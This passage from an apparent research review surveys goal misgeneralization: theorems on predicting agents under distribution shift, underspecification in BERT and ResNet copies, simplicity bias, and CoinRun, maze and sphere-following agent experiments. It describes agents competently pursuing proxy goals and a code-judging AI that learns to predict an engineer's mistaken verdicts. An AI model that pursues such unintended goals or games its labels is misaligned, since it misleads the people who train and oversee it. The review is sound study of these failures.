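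Take the simplest case, in which utility Y is 0 or 1 and the agent has no further information about the individual case. The shift forces some variable Z to take the value z. In a share P_d(z) of the known cases with decision d, Z had this value anyway, and the observer has seen how those turned out. In the remaining cases, forcing Z to be z might lead to any utility from 0 to 1. The agent can therefore expect a utility from d between

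L(d) = P_d(Y = 1, Z = z) and

H(d) = P_d(Y = 1, Z = z) + 1 − P_d(Z = z).

The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if there is another decision d whose worst case is better than the best case for d*:

L(d) > H(d*).

The main theorem of Bellot and colleagues generalizes this to agents that have information about each case.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's blood pressure, Z, affects the outcome, and 40 percent of patients have Z = 1. The AI is then used for patients who take a second drug that sets Z to 1. In the known data, 40 percent of all patients who got A had both Z = 1 and a good outcome, compared with 20 percent of those who got B. After the shift, the expected utility is therefore between 0.4 and 1 for A and between 0.2 and 0.8 for B. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

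Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the data perfectly. In the first model, treatment A would help 80 percent of the new patients and treatment B 20 percent. In the second, A would help 40 percent and B 80 percent. An AI with the first model gives all the new patients A, and an AI with the second gives them all B. The observer can't tell which AI is in use. Neither AI behaves randomly, but only because the theorem assumes that the agent is consistent.

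An observer can predict better when the condition is common in the known cases. Suppose 90 percent of patients had Z = 1, and the shares with both Z = 1 and a good outcome were 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B. The ranges would then be 0.8 to 0.9 for A and 0.2 to 0.3 for B, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose A. But if the decision doesn't affect Z, this simple version of the bound can rule anything out only if Z = z in more than half of the known cases. Both ranges widen as the condition becomes rarer, and they run from 0 to 1 when its probability is zero. The coin is never on a ledge in the CoinRun training levels, so by this theorem an observer who watched the agent there would learn nothing about what it will do when the coin is on a ledge.

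Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows the ranges, while vague information about the shift widens them. If the agent learns only that something about Z has changed, but not how, no past behavior can rule out any decision. Small errors in the agent's beliefs have a smaller effect. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the medical AI's probabilities to differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions, the lower bound on A's advantage over B fell from −0.4 to −0.55.

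These results depend on the observer knowing what the agent is trying to maximize. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that pursues its own notion of a patient's health instead of the measured one. If the AI's notion counts at least 90 percent of the patients with good measurements as healthy, whatever their treatment and blood pressure, A's advantage over B is at least −0.64. If the observer can assume nothing about how the two notions relate, this lower bound drops to −1, which excludes nothing because it is the lowest possible value.

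The dam example has the same weakness. From an agent that switched at q = 0.5, we inferred that it assigns a flood a probability of 50 percent when the gate is open, because we knew that moving the herd gains 3 if there is a flood and loses 1 if there isn't. If moving the herd gained only 1, the agent would need an overall flood probability of 50 percent before it moved the herd, and the same switch would mean that it considers a flood certain when the gate is open. We could find the agent's utilities by announcing various flood probabilities directly and watching its decisions, but this requires observing the agent under new shifts, not just in training.

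### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Friedl and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent's goal is the one the developers trained it on. In their formal definition of goal-environment ambiguity, which fits the usual CoinRun levels, the same policies are optimal for the training objective U and some other objective Ũ under every distribution σ in the training set S:

argmax_π E_σ[U | π] = argmax_π E_σ[Ũ | π] for every σ in S.

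If even one level in a million had its coin on a ledge, this condition would fail, because ignoring that coin would no longer be optimal. But the definition is about optimal policies, and training rarely produces those.

Ambiguity is harmless if the two goals also agree everywhere else, so Friedl and colleagues add a second condition. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, under some shift, every policy that is optimal for Ũ performs very badly as measured by U. For example, if touching the coin ends the level and a shift places the coin on a ledge, an agent that is optimal for reaching the right end has to avoid the coin, so the two goals substantially diverge.

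They then prove that if the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and the training process might return any agent that is optimal in training, then it might return one that misgeneralizes. Consider an agent that is optimal for Ũ under all distributions. Because of the ambiguity, it is also optimal for U throughout training, so the process might return it. Under the shift where the goals diverge, this agent competently pursues Ũ and performs very badly as measured by U.

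One of their examples is an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if all the training labels are right, two policies fit them: report whether the code is correct, or report what the engineer would conclude. These policies give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, only the second policy fits the labels, so the AI gets the most reward by predicting the engineer's verdict, mistakes included.

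This result is not evidence that misgeneralization is likely, and the same proof equally supports the opposing view. An agent that plays perfectly when the coin is at the right end and moves at random otherwise is also optimal throughout training, so a process that might return any agent that is optimal in training might return this one. Which of these agents a real training process returns depends on its inductive biases.

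## What decides a network's outputs off-distribution

A trained network is a fixed formula. An image classifier multiplies the pixel values by its weights, adds constants, applies a simple function to the results and repeats this layer by layer until it has a score for each label. The calculation works for any image of the right size, even one of random dots, so the network has a definite output even for inputs that nobody thought of during training. Learning theory offers no general guarantees about such outputs, as Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) also note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*. The evidence therefore comes mostly from experiments, many on networks that classify or predict.

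### How training settles what the data leave open

A model with two weights can show how training picks one function among many. It outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example the two inputs are equal and the correct output is the same number, so inputs of 3 and 3 should give 3. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly. But for inputs of 1 and 0, which never occur in training, the model outputs w₁, and the data don't determine w₁.

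The training procedure does. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, and because the inputs are always equal, it changes both weights by the same amount. If both start at 0, both end at 0.5. Other choices lead elsewhere:

| Training recipe | Final weights | Output for inputs 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The weights start at 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 |
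| Both start at 0, but the optimizer takes steps three times as large for w₁ | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The architecture has no connection to x₁ | 0 and 1 | 0 |

The order of the examples makes no difference here, because every example moves the weights along the same line. Order can matter in a deep network, where training can end at many different low-loss weight settings and the order can influence which one it reaches.

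D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a model that forecasts an epidemic from early case numbers by learning the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that people stay infectious. Cases initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day, but at the peak, 0.4 percent of the population is infected in the first case and 30 percent in the second. Both forecasts are smooth curves, but the choice between them is arbitrary because it depends on the value of D at which training starts.

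D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favor the wrong cue, as in Colored MNIST. Identically trained models should fail in the same way there, and they did. With underspecification, such models should instead differ from one another.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested how much such models differ. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples similar to the training data, two copies gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, on which guessing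 would score 50 percent.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Swaps: "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Passives: "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Passives where the implication holds | 99% | 100% | 100% |

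A copy that scores 0 percent on swaps gives the same wrong answer every time rather than guessing, as it would if it followed the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. On passives, nearly all answers from all 100 copies fit this rule. The copies therefore agree closely on some unfamiliar sentences and differ greatly on others.

Scores on swaps ranged from 0 to 66 percent across runs, but this doesn't show that each copy was consistent. The standard deviation was 17 percentage points. From this and the average, we can calculate that one copy gives the same answer to two randomly chosen swaps about 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for two different copies. If each copy always gave one answer, the first figure would be 100 percent. Much of the variation is therefore between sentences within a copy. It may not be noise, since a copy might respond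 to particular verbs or nouns, but we can't tell from the scores.

Some evidence suggests that the copies follow different strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that the more successful copies used syntax, while the others treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. It also cites Juneja and colleagues' finding that the two groups' weights lie in separate regions of low loss.

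Small differences between runs deserve less attention because the choice of test examples can produce them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 over the whole distribution. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation came from differences between the runs themselves. Sampling can't explain the results on swaps either, since it would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points even with only 100 test sentences.

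### Image classifiers that share their mistakes

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the photo collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. They tested both sets on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of objects in unusual settings and positions.

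| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Two copies agree on ImageNet | 84.0% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Two copies agree on ObjectNet | 49.1% | 74.7% |
| Two copies give the same wrong answer on ObjectNet | at least 23.2% | at least 22.7% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Two ResNets agree on 49.1 percent of images but can both be right on at most 25.9 percent, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least the remaining 23.2 percent. If wrong answers were spread evenly over only the 112 other categories in this test, two ResNets would give the same wrong answer on less than 1 percent of images.

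These numbers partly support both sides. The ResNets disagreed on 16 percent of the ImageNet pictures and 51 percent of the ObjectNet pictures, so the shift made it much harder to predict one copy's answers from another's. But the separately trained networks also shared many wrong answers, which independent noise would almost never produce, so those mistakes were systematic. The BiT copies disagreed less, perhaps partly because they all started from the same pretrained network.

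The differences between copies were also partly systematic. Accuracies on ObjectNet varied more than they would have if errors had been distributed randomly among the copies, but this was not clearly true of accuracies on ImageNet. Two networks that detect eye disease gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from four types of camera included in their training data, but not for images from a fifth type that was not included.

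In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues used 100 fine-tuned copies of a larger BERT that rated how similar two sentences were. They checked whether each copy rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Across professions, the correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women ranged from 0.3 in some copies to 0.7 in others. The random seed influenced how strongly a copy relied on the stereotype, but copies with a correlation of 0.7 applied it fairly consistently.

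### When accuracy falls by a predictable amount

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data for more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to deep networks. Models usually did worse on the shifted data, but for many shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data almost determined its accuracy on shifted data. After a standard rescaling of both accuracies, a straight line accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in accuracy among 1,060 models on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. For satellite images from later years, a line accounted for 98.4 percent. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the same line.

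Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes form round clouds centered on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

s = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now let the shift multiply the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also move their centers in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so this movement has little effect. The new accuracy is close to

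Φ((α/γ) · s).

If α/γ is 0.7, an accuracy of 90 percent falls to about 82 percent, and an accuracy of 99 percent falls to about 95 percent. The argument fails if someone chooses the direction of the shift to target a particular model. In a theoretical example by D'Amour and colleagues, a small shift chosen to target one network tripled its error but hardly affected another network that had the same error on data from the training distribution.

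Some real shifts also break the pattern. Models that detected tumors in tissue samples with 95 percent accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent at a new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, the line relating accuracy on the original pictures to accuracy on the noisy ones accounted for only 44 percent of the variation. This rose to 93 percent when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures.

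High accuracy under distribution shift limits how random a model can be. With ten equally common categories, a model that is right 80 percent of the time can be guessing on at most 22 percent of the pictures. But even when we can predict a model's accuracy, we may not be able to predict its individual answers. The 50 ResNets' accuracies on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, yet two of the models disagreed on half the pictures.

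### A fallback answer for strange inputs

According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), the prevailing belief in machine learning is that deep networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and are often confidently wrong. This is close to the view that off-distribution behavior is noise, although it concerns predictions rather than goals. For this belief, the paper cites experiments on overconfident networks and on images that fool them, not theorems about i.i.d. data.

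In Kang and colleagues' own experiments, however, outputs tended to move toward the *optimal constant solution* as inputs became less familiar. This is the one output that would minimize the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common categories, it is a probability of 10 percent for each. The tendency appeared across eight datasets, three loss functions and two kinds of architecture. They measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training data. The evidence from text is weaker because it comes from one dataset of product reviews, and they kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified. The model's predictions on such reviews may have been less confident anyway, however familiar the reviews were.

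To explain the tendency, Kang and colleagues looked inside the networks. Each layer multiplies the signal from the previous layer by a matrix of weights and adds constants. In the later layers, these matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the signals from familiar inputs lie mostly along them. The signal from an unfamiliar input lies partly outside these directions, so it gets weaker from layer to layer until the constants dominate the output. Kang and colleagues calculated the output that the constants alone would produce and found that it was close to the optimal constant solution.

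The loss function therefore influences what a network does with strange inputs. Suppose a network earns 1 point for naming the right category out of ten, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. Without seeing the picture, naming any category would earn

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−4) = −3.5

points on average, so abstaining is better. Networks trained to predict these points abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never did, because abstaining was never the correct answer in their training.

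There were exceptions. Outputs moved away from the constant when someone had altered the inputs to mislead the network. A network that estimated people's ages also predicted higher ages when the researchers added speckled noise to the photos. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, it erred by applying a familiar cue where the cue no longer worked, as on Colored MNIST.

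### The preference for simple functions

Many rules fit any set of training data, and networks tend to learn the simpler ones. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured this preference using functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2^128 such functions. They gave networks random weights 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function each network computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, measured by how poorly the list of its 128 answers compresses.

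Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 · 10^19 functions fit the training answers, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the rest. The networks did much better than chance when the correct function was simple. To test whether the preference for simplicity was responsible, the researchers weakened it by starting one type of network with larger random weights. These networks still fit the training answers perfectly but did significantly worse on simple functions.

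The argument for noise depends on a learner like the random one, and real networks are very different from it. Even in networks with a weakened preference for simple functions, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Steven Byrnes's way of counting predicts this. The result also fits well with networks learning unintended rules, because the function that networks with the usual preference learned most often was typically simpler than the correct one. However, the experiment did not involve a change of distribution, because the training and test inputs came from the same small set.

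We can't predict which rule a network will learn from a preference for simplicity alone, because two measures of simplicity could rank the same pair of rules differently. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) calls defining "simple" for a neural function a fundamental obstacle and proposes measuring how nonlinear the function is. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a measure based on frequencies.

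Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make the idea more precise. They suggest that a network acts like a program that compresses the training labels into as few bits as possible. With N examples, the rule p that it learns is the one with the smallest

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost.

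Suppose pictures of digits have three cues: a color, the digit's shape, and a watermark from a long list that one would have to memorize.

| Rule based on | L(p) | D(p) | Best when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 100 bits | 0.3 bits | below 5,000 |
| Shape | 1,100 bits | 0.1 bits | between 5,000 and 90,000 |
| Watermark and all other cues | 10,100 bits | 0 bits | above 90,000 |

If shape is the only cue that stays reliable after a shift, more training data first helps and then hurts. These numbers are made up, but Marty and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST with these three cues and report that networks moved between them as the theory predicts. In CoinRun, the coin rule and the right-end rule both predict the training data perfectly, so D(p) is 0 for both, and the theory favors the simpler rule regardless of the number of training levels.

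Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in Bayesian learning, where a simple solution can be more probable than a more accurate, complex one when data are limited. They worry that the simple solution might be misaligned. They also note that ordinary training does not always find the most probable solution under Bayesian theory.

### Large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used older networks that are small by today's standards. Repeating McCoy and colleagues' comparison from the start of training would mean training a large language model dozens of times, and no one seems to have made such a comparison for the largest current models.

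Recent work gives no sign that the preference for simplicity disappears in modern architectures. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes research showing that these architectures are sharply skewed toward simple functions, often before any training. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), which concerns large models that learn from many kinds of measurements over time, says that larger networks often favor simpler solutions but that nobody has fully explained why. The preference can also be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a study that used this preference to construct noisy datasets from which transformers, the architecture behind current language models, failed to learn.

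It is also harder to tell what counts as off-distribution for a large model. Kang and colleagues' measure of unfamiliarity requires samples of the training data, which outsiders cannot obtain if a company keeps them secret. Even with those samples, the measure can mislead, because a test set that contains only one familiar kind of picture is easy to distinguish from the training data as a whole, although the network may handle it well.

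Miller and colleagues faced a version of this problem with networks pretrained on one set of images and fine-tuned on another. They used "in-distribution" only for the fine-tuning data, while acknowledging that the pretraining data changed what the term meant. These networks stayed on the usual line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy for CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but followed a different line for wildlife photos.

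If nobody outside a company knows what data a model was trained on, a good score on a supposedly new test may just mean that the training data included similar examples. Tests like HANS are still informative because they use examples on which a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. A model's answers can show which rule it follows, whether or not it has seen similar examples before.

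### What this suggests about the moved coin

None of these networks played CoinRun, but their behavior can be compared with the three possible answers to the coin question. All 100 copies of BERT followed the same shortcut on passives, which most resembles an agent running past the coin to the wall. The preference for simple functions also suggests that an agent would run to the wall if "go to the right end" is the simpler rule for a network, but would take the coin if "get the coin" is simpler. Either way, this preference is evidence against behavior without a pattern.

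The results on swaps suggest that some training runs might produce agents that take the coin, while others might produce agents that run to the wall. The results are also consistent with agents that do each some of the time, with or without a pattern. The ResNets' disagreement on ObjectNet is the best evidence here that there is no pattern, but their shared mistakes limit how much of their behavior can be noise.

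Miller and colleagues' results support expecting the network to take the coin when the shift is mild and the intended rule and another rule still lead to the same behavior. Moving the coin makes the rules disagree, so the tumor detectors, whose accuracy at a new hospital ranged from chance to 95 percent, are probably a better comparison.

Kang and colleagues' results fit none of the three answers. An agent that fell back on a constant output would ignore the screen and choose each move with a fixed probability, perhaps usually moving right because that was the most common move in training. Those probabilities could be predicted from the training data, so the behavior would not be noise in the relevant sense. It would not be goal pursuit either, because an agent that ignores obstacles would not reliably reach the coin, the wall or anywhere else. This fallback seems more likely on a screen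 full of static than on an ordinary level with one coin out of place. Kang and colleagues left tasks with many steps to future research.

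## Experiments on whether agents and language models stay consistent under shift

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin, got past the obstacles and went to the end of the level. This happened across several training runs with different random seeds.

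Counting the coins that agents collect would obscure this result, because an agent on its way to the right end can run into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, which repeats the experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may just come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

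Langosco and colleagues also tested which unintended rule their agent followed. Its behavior so far fit both "go to the right end" and "go to the tall wall," so they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept moving right and passed through. If its true rate of doing this were below 97.4 percent, the chance of 114 passes in a row would be below 5 percent.

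One part of the network chooses moves, and another, the critic, predicts future reward and helps train the first. The critic's predictions were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and they hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

An agent in a maze behaved similarly. It learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases. An agent choosing at random would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of picking the gem that often.

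In another game, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in the corner of the screen. It was still moving toward keys, but not competently enough to achieve anything.

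Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that can separate such cases in a toy world. It measures whether optimizing some reward explains an agent's path better than following an arbitrary policy does. They applied it to artificial paths on a 20-by-20 grid. The test gave paths that led to the goal's old location a 99.99 percent probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7 percent for paths that moved at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

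### When competence survives

Shah and colleagues got the same agent both to pursue the wrong goal competently and to break down. The agent moves through a simulated landscape and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes from game to game. In training, an expert bot in the same landscape visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it.

The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles from sphere to sphere and received repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing that seemed coherent. This hurt its score less, because standing still or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 point, while following the anti-expert earned a large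 negative total.

Both changes took the agent outside its training distribution. The results plausibly differed because a new partner leaves the agent's vision and movement intact, while a flipped image breaks the connection between what the agent sees and where its moves take it. Moving a coin is more like changing the partner. If this explanation is right, whether behavior stays directed depends on which skills still work, and we can't predict it just from knowing that an input is off-distribution.

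An agent's behavior can also fall between two goals. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, apples earn points and shields protect against monsters. They trained one agent on games of 25 moves, during which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on games of 200 moves. Once the monsters were gone, it still collected apples, but fewer than it could have, because it kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained on games of 100 moves had learned what to do without monsters and played almost exactly like one trained on games of 200.

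Researchers designed most of these tests to expose an unintended goal, so the tests show that a system can pursue a goal consistently under shift, but not how common this is.

### Choices between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young tested the expectation that agents behave erratically under shift, without picking an unintended goal in advance. Their agents receive images of small mazes and move one square at a time. In the basic version, a training maze contains a single object, such as a red cross. Reaching it earns 1 point and ends the episode, and every other move subtracts 0.1 points.

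Brown and Young trained one agent toward each of 12 goal objects, which came in three colors and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent toward a second object, with one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

Next, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects. They tested all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some of which had a color or shape that none of the 108 agents had encountered. Each agent went through 100 mazes per pairing, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 moves. The agents' training had not rewarded them for choosing consistently between two objects.

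To measure consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses object A over object B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If A scores 1 point more than B, the agent should choose A 73 percent of the time. If B also scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88 percent of the time. An agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A would not fit any set of scores.

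Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairings and used them to predict the agent's more frequent choice in the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every pairing once. The predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time. If an agent had a separate, arbitrary favorite in each pairing, its choices in some pairings would not help predict its choices in others, and the predictions would be right about half the time. The figure is an average over nearly 300 agents, including 190 that Brown and Young trained in a larger set of conditions, such as mazes with a second object that earned nothing.

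Two details limit this result. The accuracy figure leaves out pairings in which the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. An agent that chose at random would produce mostly such near-ties, so the accuracy does not show how decisive the agents were. The agents also typically did not pursue most objects. On a scale where 0 stands for reaching nothing in time, the average object had a negative score. A skeptic can fairly say that an agent shows no goal pursuit in a maze where it reaches neither object. But the agents' choices were not erratic, because a ranking determined which objects they pursued.

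The rankings depended on what the agents had learned to reach. Shape usually mattered more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest. Langosco and colleagues' agent, by contrast, preferred the yellow gem to the red line, following color over shape. The cue that prevails can therefore differ between setups, even when agents follow their cue consistently.

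Brown and Young describe an agent trained first toward a blue diamond and then toward a cross. Afterwards, it still favored blue objects and diamonds as well as crosses. This counts against a second naive expectation, that agents pursue only the last goal they were trained on.

When the two goals had a feature in common, the second goal's new feature had much less influence. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to favor red even more, but it favored crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

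### Predicting choices from training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It describes an agent with ten numbers, although the agent's network has 4.8 million weights. In the simplest version, each number is the value of one color or shape, and an object's value is the sum of its two features' values. Simulated training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed total and leaves all other values unchanged.

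Suppose that total is 1.4, which is close to the one they fitted, that all values start at 0, and that all features rise equally fast. Training toward a red diamond then gives red and diamond 0.7 each. When the goal changes to a red cross, that object is already worth 0.7 because it is red. The missing 0.7 is divided between red and cross:

| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
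| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The second agent keeps its early preference for diamonds, favors red more strongly and learns only half as much about crosses. Given a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, it would go to the diamond in 59 percent of the cases where it reached either one, even though its most recent goal was a cross. The order of training matters here because the goals share a color. If they shared no feature, this simple version would give the same values in either order. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order in such cases.

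The full method lets the values of different features rise at different speeds and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. According to the fit, training toward a black cross raises the value of crosses almost seven times as much as it raises the value of black. The method uses 57 fitted parameters, shared across all 298 agents, and predicts each agent's choices from its training history alone.

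In 87.7 percent of pairings with a clear difference, these predictions correctly identified the object that the agent reached more often. Counting only the mazes in which an agent reached one of the objects lowered this to 79.0 percent. On the first measure, a version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3 percent of pairings. A version that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87.1 percent, so the effects of order are real but small overall. Brown and Young fitted and tested these versions on the same agents, but the method's average error was nearly as low for agents they had left out of the fitting. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted agents with two stages much better than uniform guessing.

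The success of these predictions also suggests that chance variation between training runs did not determine most of each agent's ranking. If it had, training history would have predicted the rankings poorly. Brown and Young could not test this directly because they trained only one agent per history, so they had no agents that differed only in their random seed.

The experiments are small, and their design makes consistent behavior more likely. They use one kind of network, one training algorithm and simple mazes, with at most two stages of training. Only the objects and their combinations change, while the walls, the controls and the task of walking to an object stay the same. If an agent's view had been flipped, it might not have reached enough objects to have a ranking of them. The results refute the claim that behavior outside the training distribution must be patternless, but they do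 not show how much patternless behavior larger changes would cause.

### Changing the training levels

If agents pursue unintended goals because the training levels don't distinguish those goals from the intended one, adding levels that do should help. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, and the agents went for the moved coin far more often. Adding more such levels helped further.

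*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines the rarity of levels that distinguish an intended goal from an unintended one, called the *proxy*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is *distinguishing* if some optimal policy for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount C. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets later. In the usual CoinRun experiment, α is 0.

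Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, but in practice it only finds a policy within some margin ε of the best. Let the total reward in each level lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the fraction of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may return this policy. For example, if the margin is 0.01 and one level in 1,000 has a ledge coin, an agent that ignores ledge coins loses at most 0.001 on average, which is within the margin.

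Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead propose minimizing the agent's worst-case regret, which is its largest shortfall from the best possible expected reward. An adversary picks the training levels to make the agent's regret as large as possible. If the agent ignored ledge coins, the adversary would pick only levels that have them, where the regret is 1.

They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret falls short of optimal performance by at most ε on any mixture of the available levels. The proof is simple when the agent can see which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the lowest worst-case regret is 0, and a policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in every level. Like exact learning, this approach replaces an average with a worst case, but it requires only that the agent do nearly as well as possible.

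In experiments with three maze games, agents given ordinary training pursued an unintended goal until enough training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In one game, the intended goal was to find cheese that usually lay in a corner, and agents kept going to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of levels. A game with keys and chests needed a similar share. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough for 1 percent of levels to distinguish the two goals.

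These agents did well at the intended goal on ordinary levels and at the proxy goal on the rare levels that distinguish the two goals. Their behavior on the rare levels is hard to explain as noise, since an agent that wanders through a maze would seldom do well at either goal.

Methods that select levels with high estimated regret usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, they all worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method worked in all three games with as few as one distinguishing level in 100,000, but it used a program that computed the best possible reward in every level. A more practical version, which used the highest reward any agent had achieved so far in the level, did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Agents in that game rarely got a high reward by chance in distinguishing levels, so the method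 underestimated the regret in those levels.

Most versions could not fix the problem when there were no distinguishing levels to begin with, because they only repeated or modified levels from the generator. One variant succeeded even then, because it could edit ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. All the methods also depend on the reward being correct in these unusual levels. For the CoinRun agent, someone must already have decided that it should get the coin when the coin is not at the end.

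### Language models and unintended generalization

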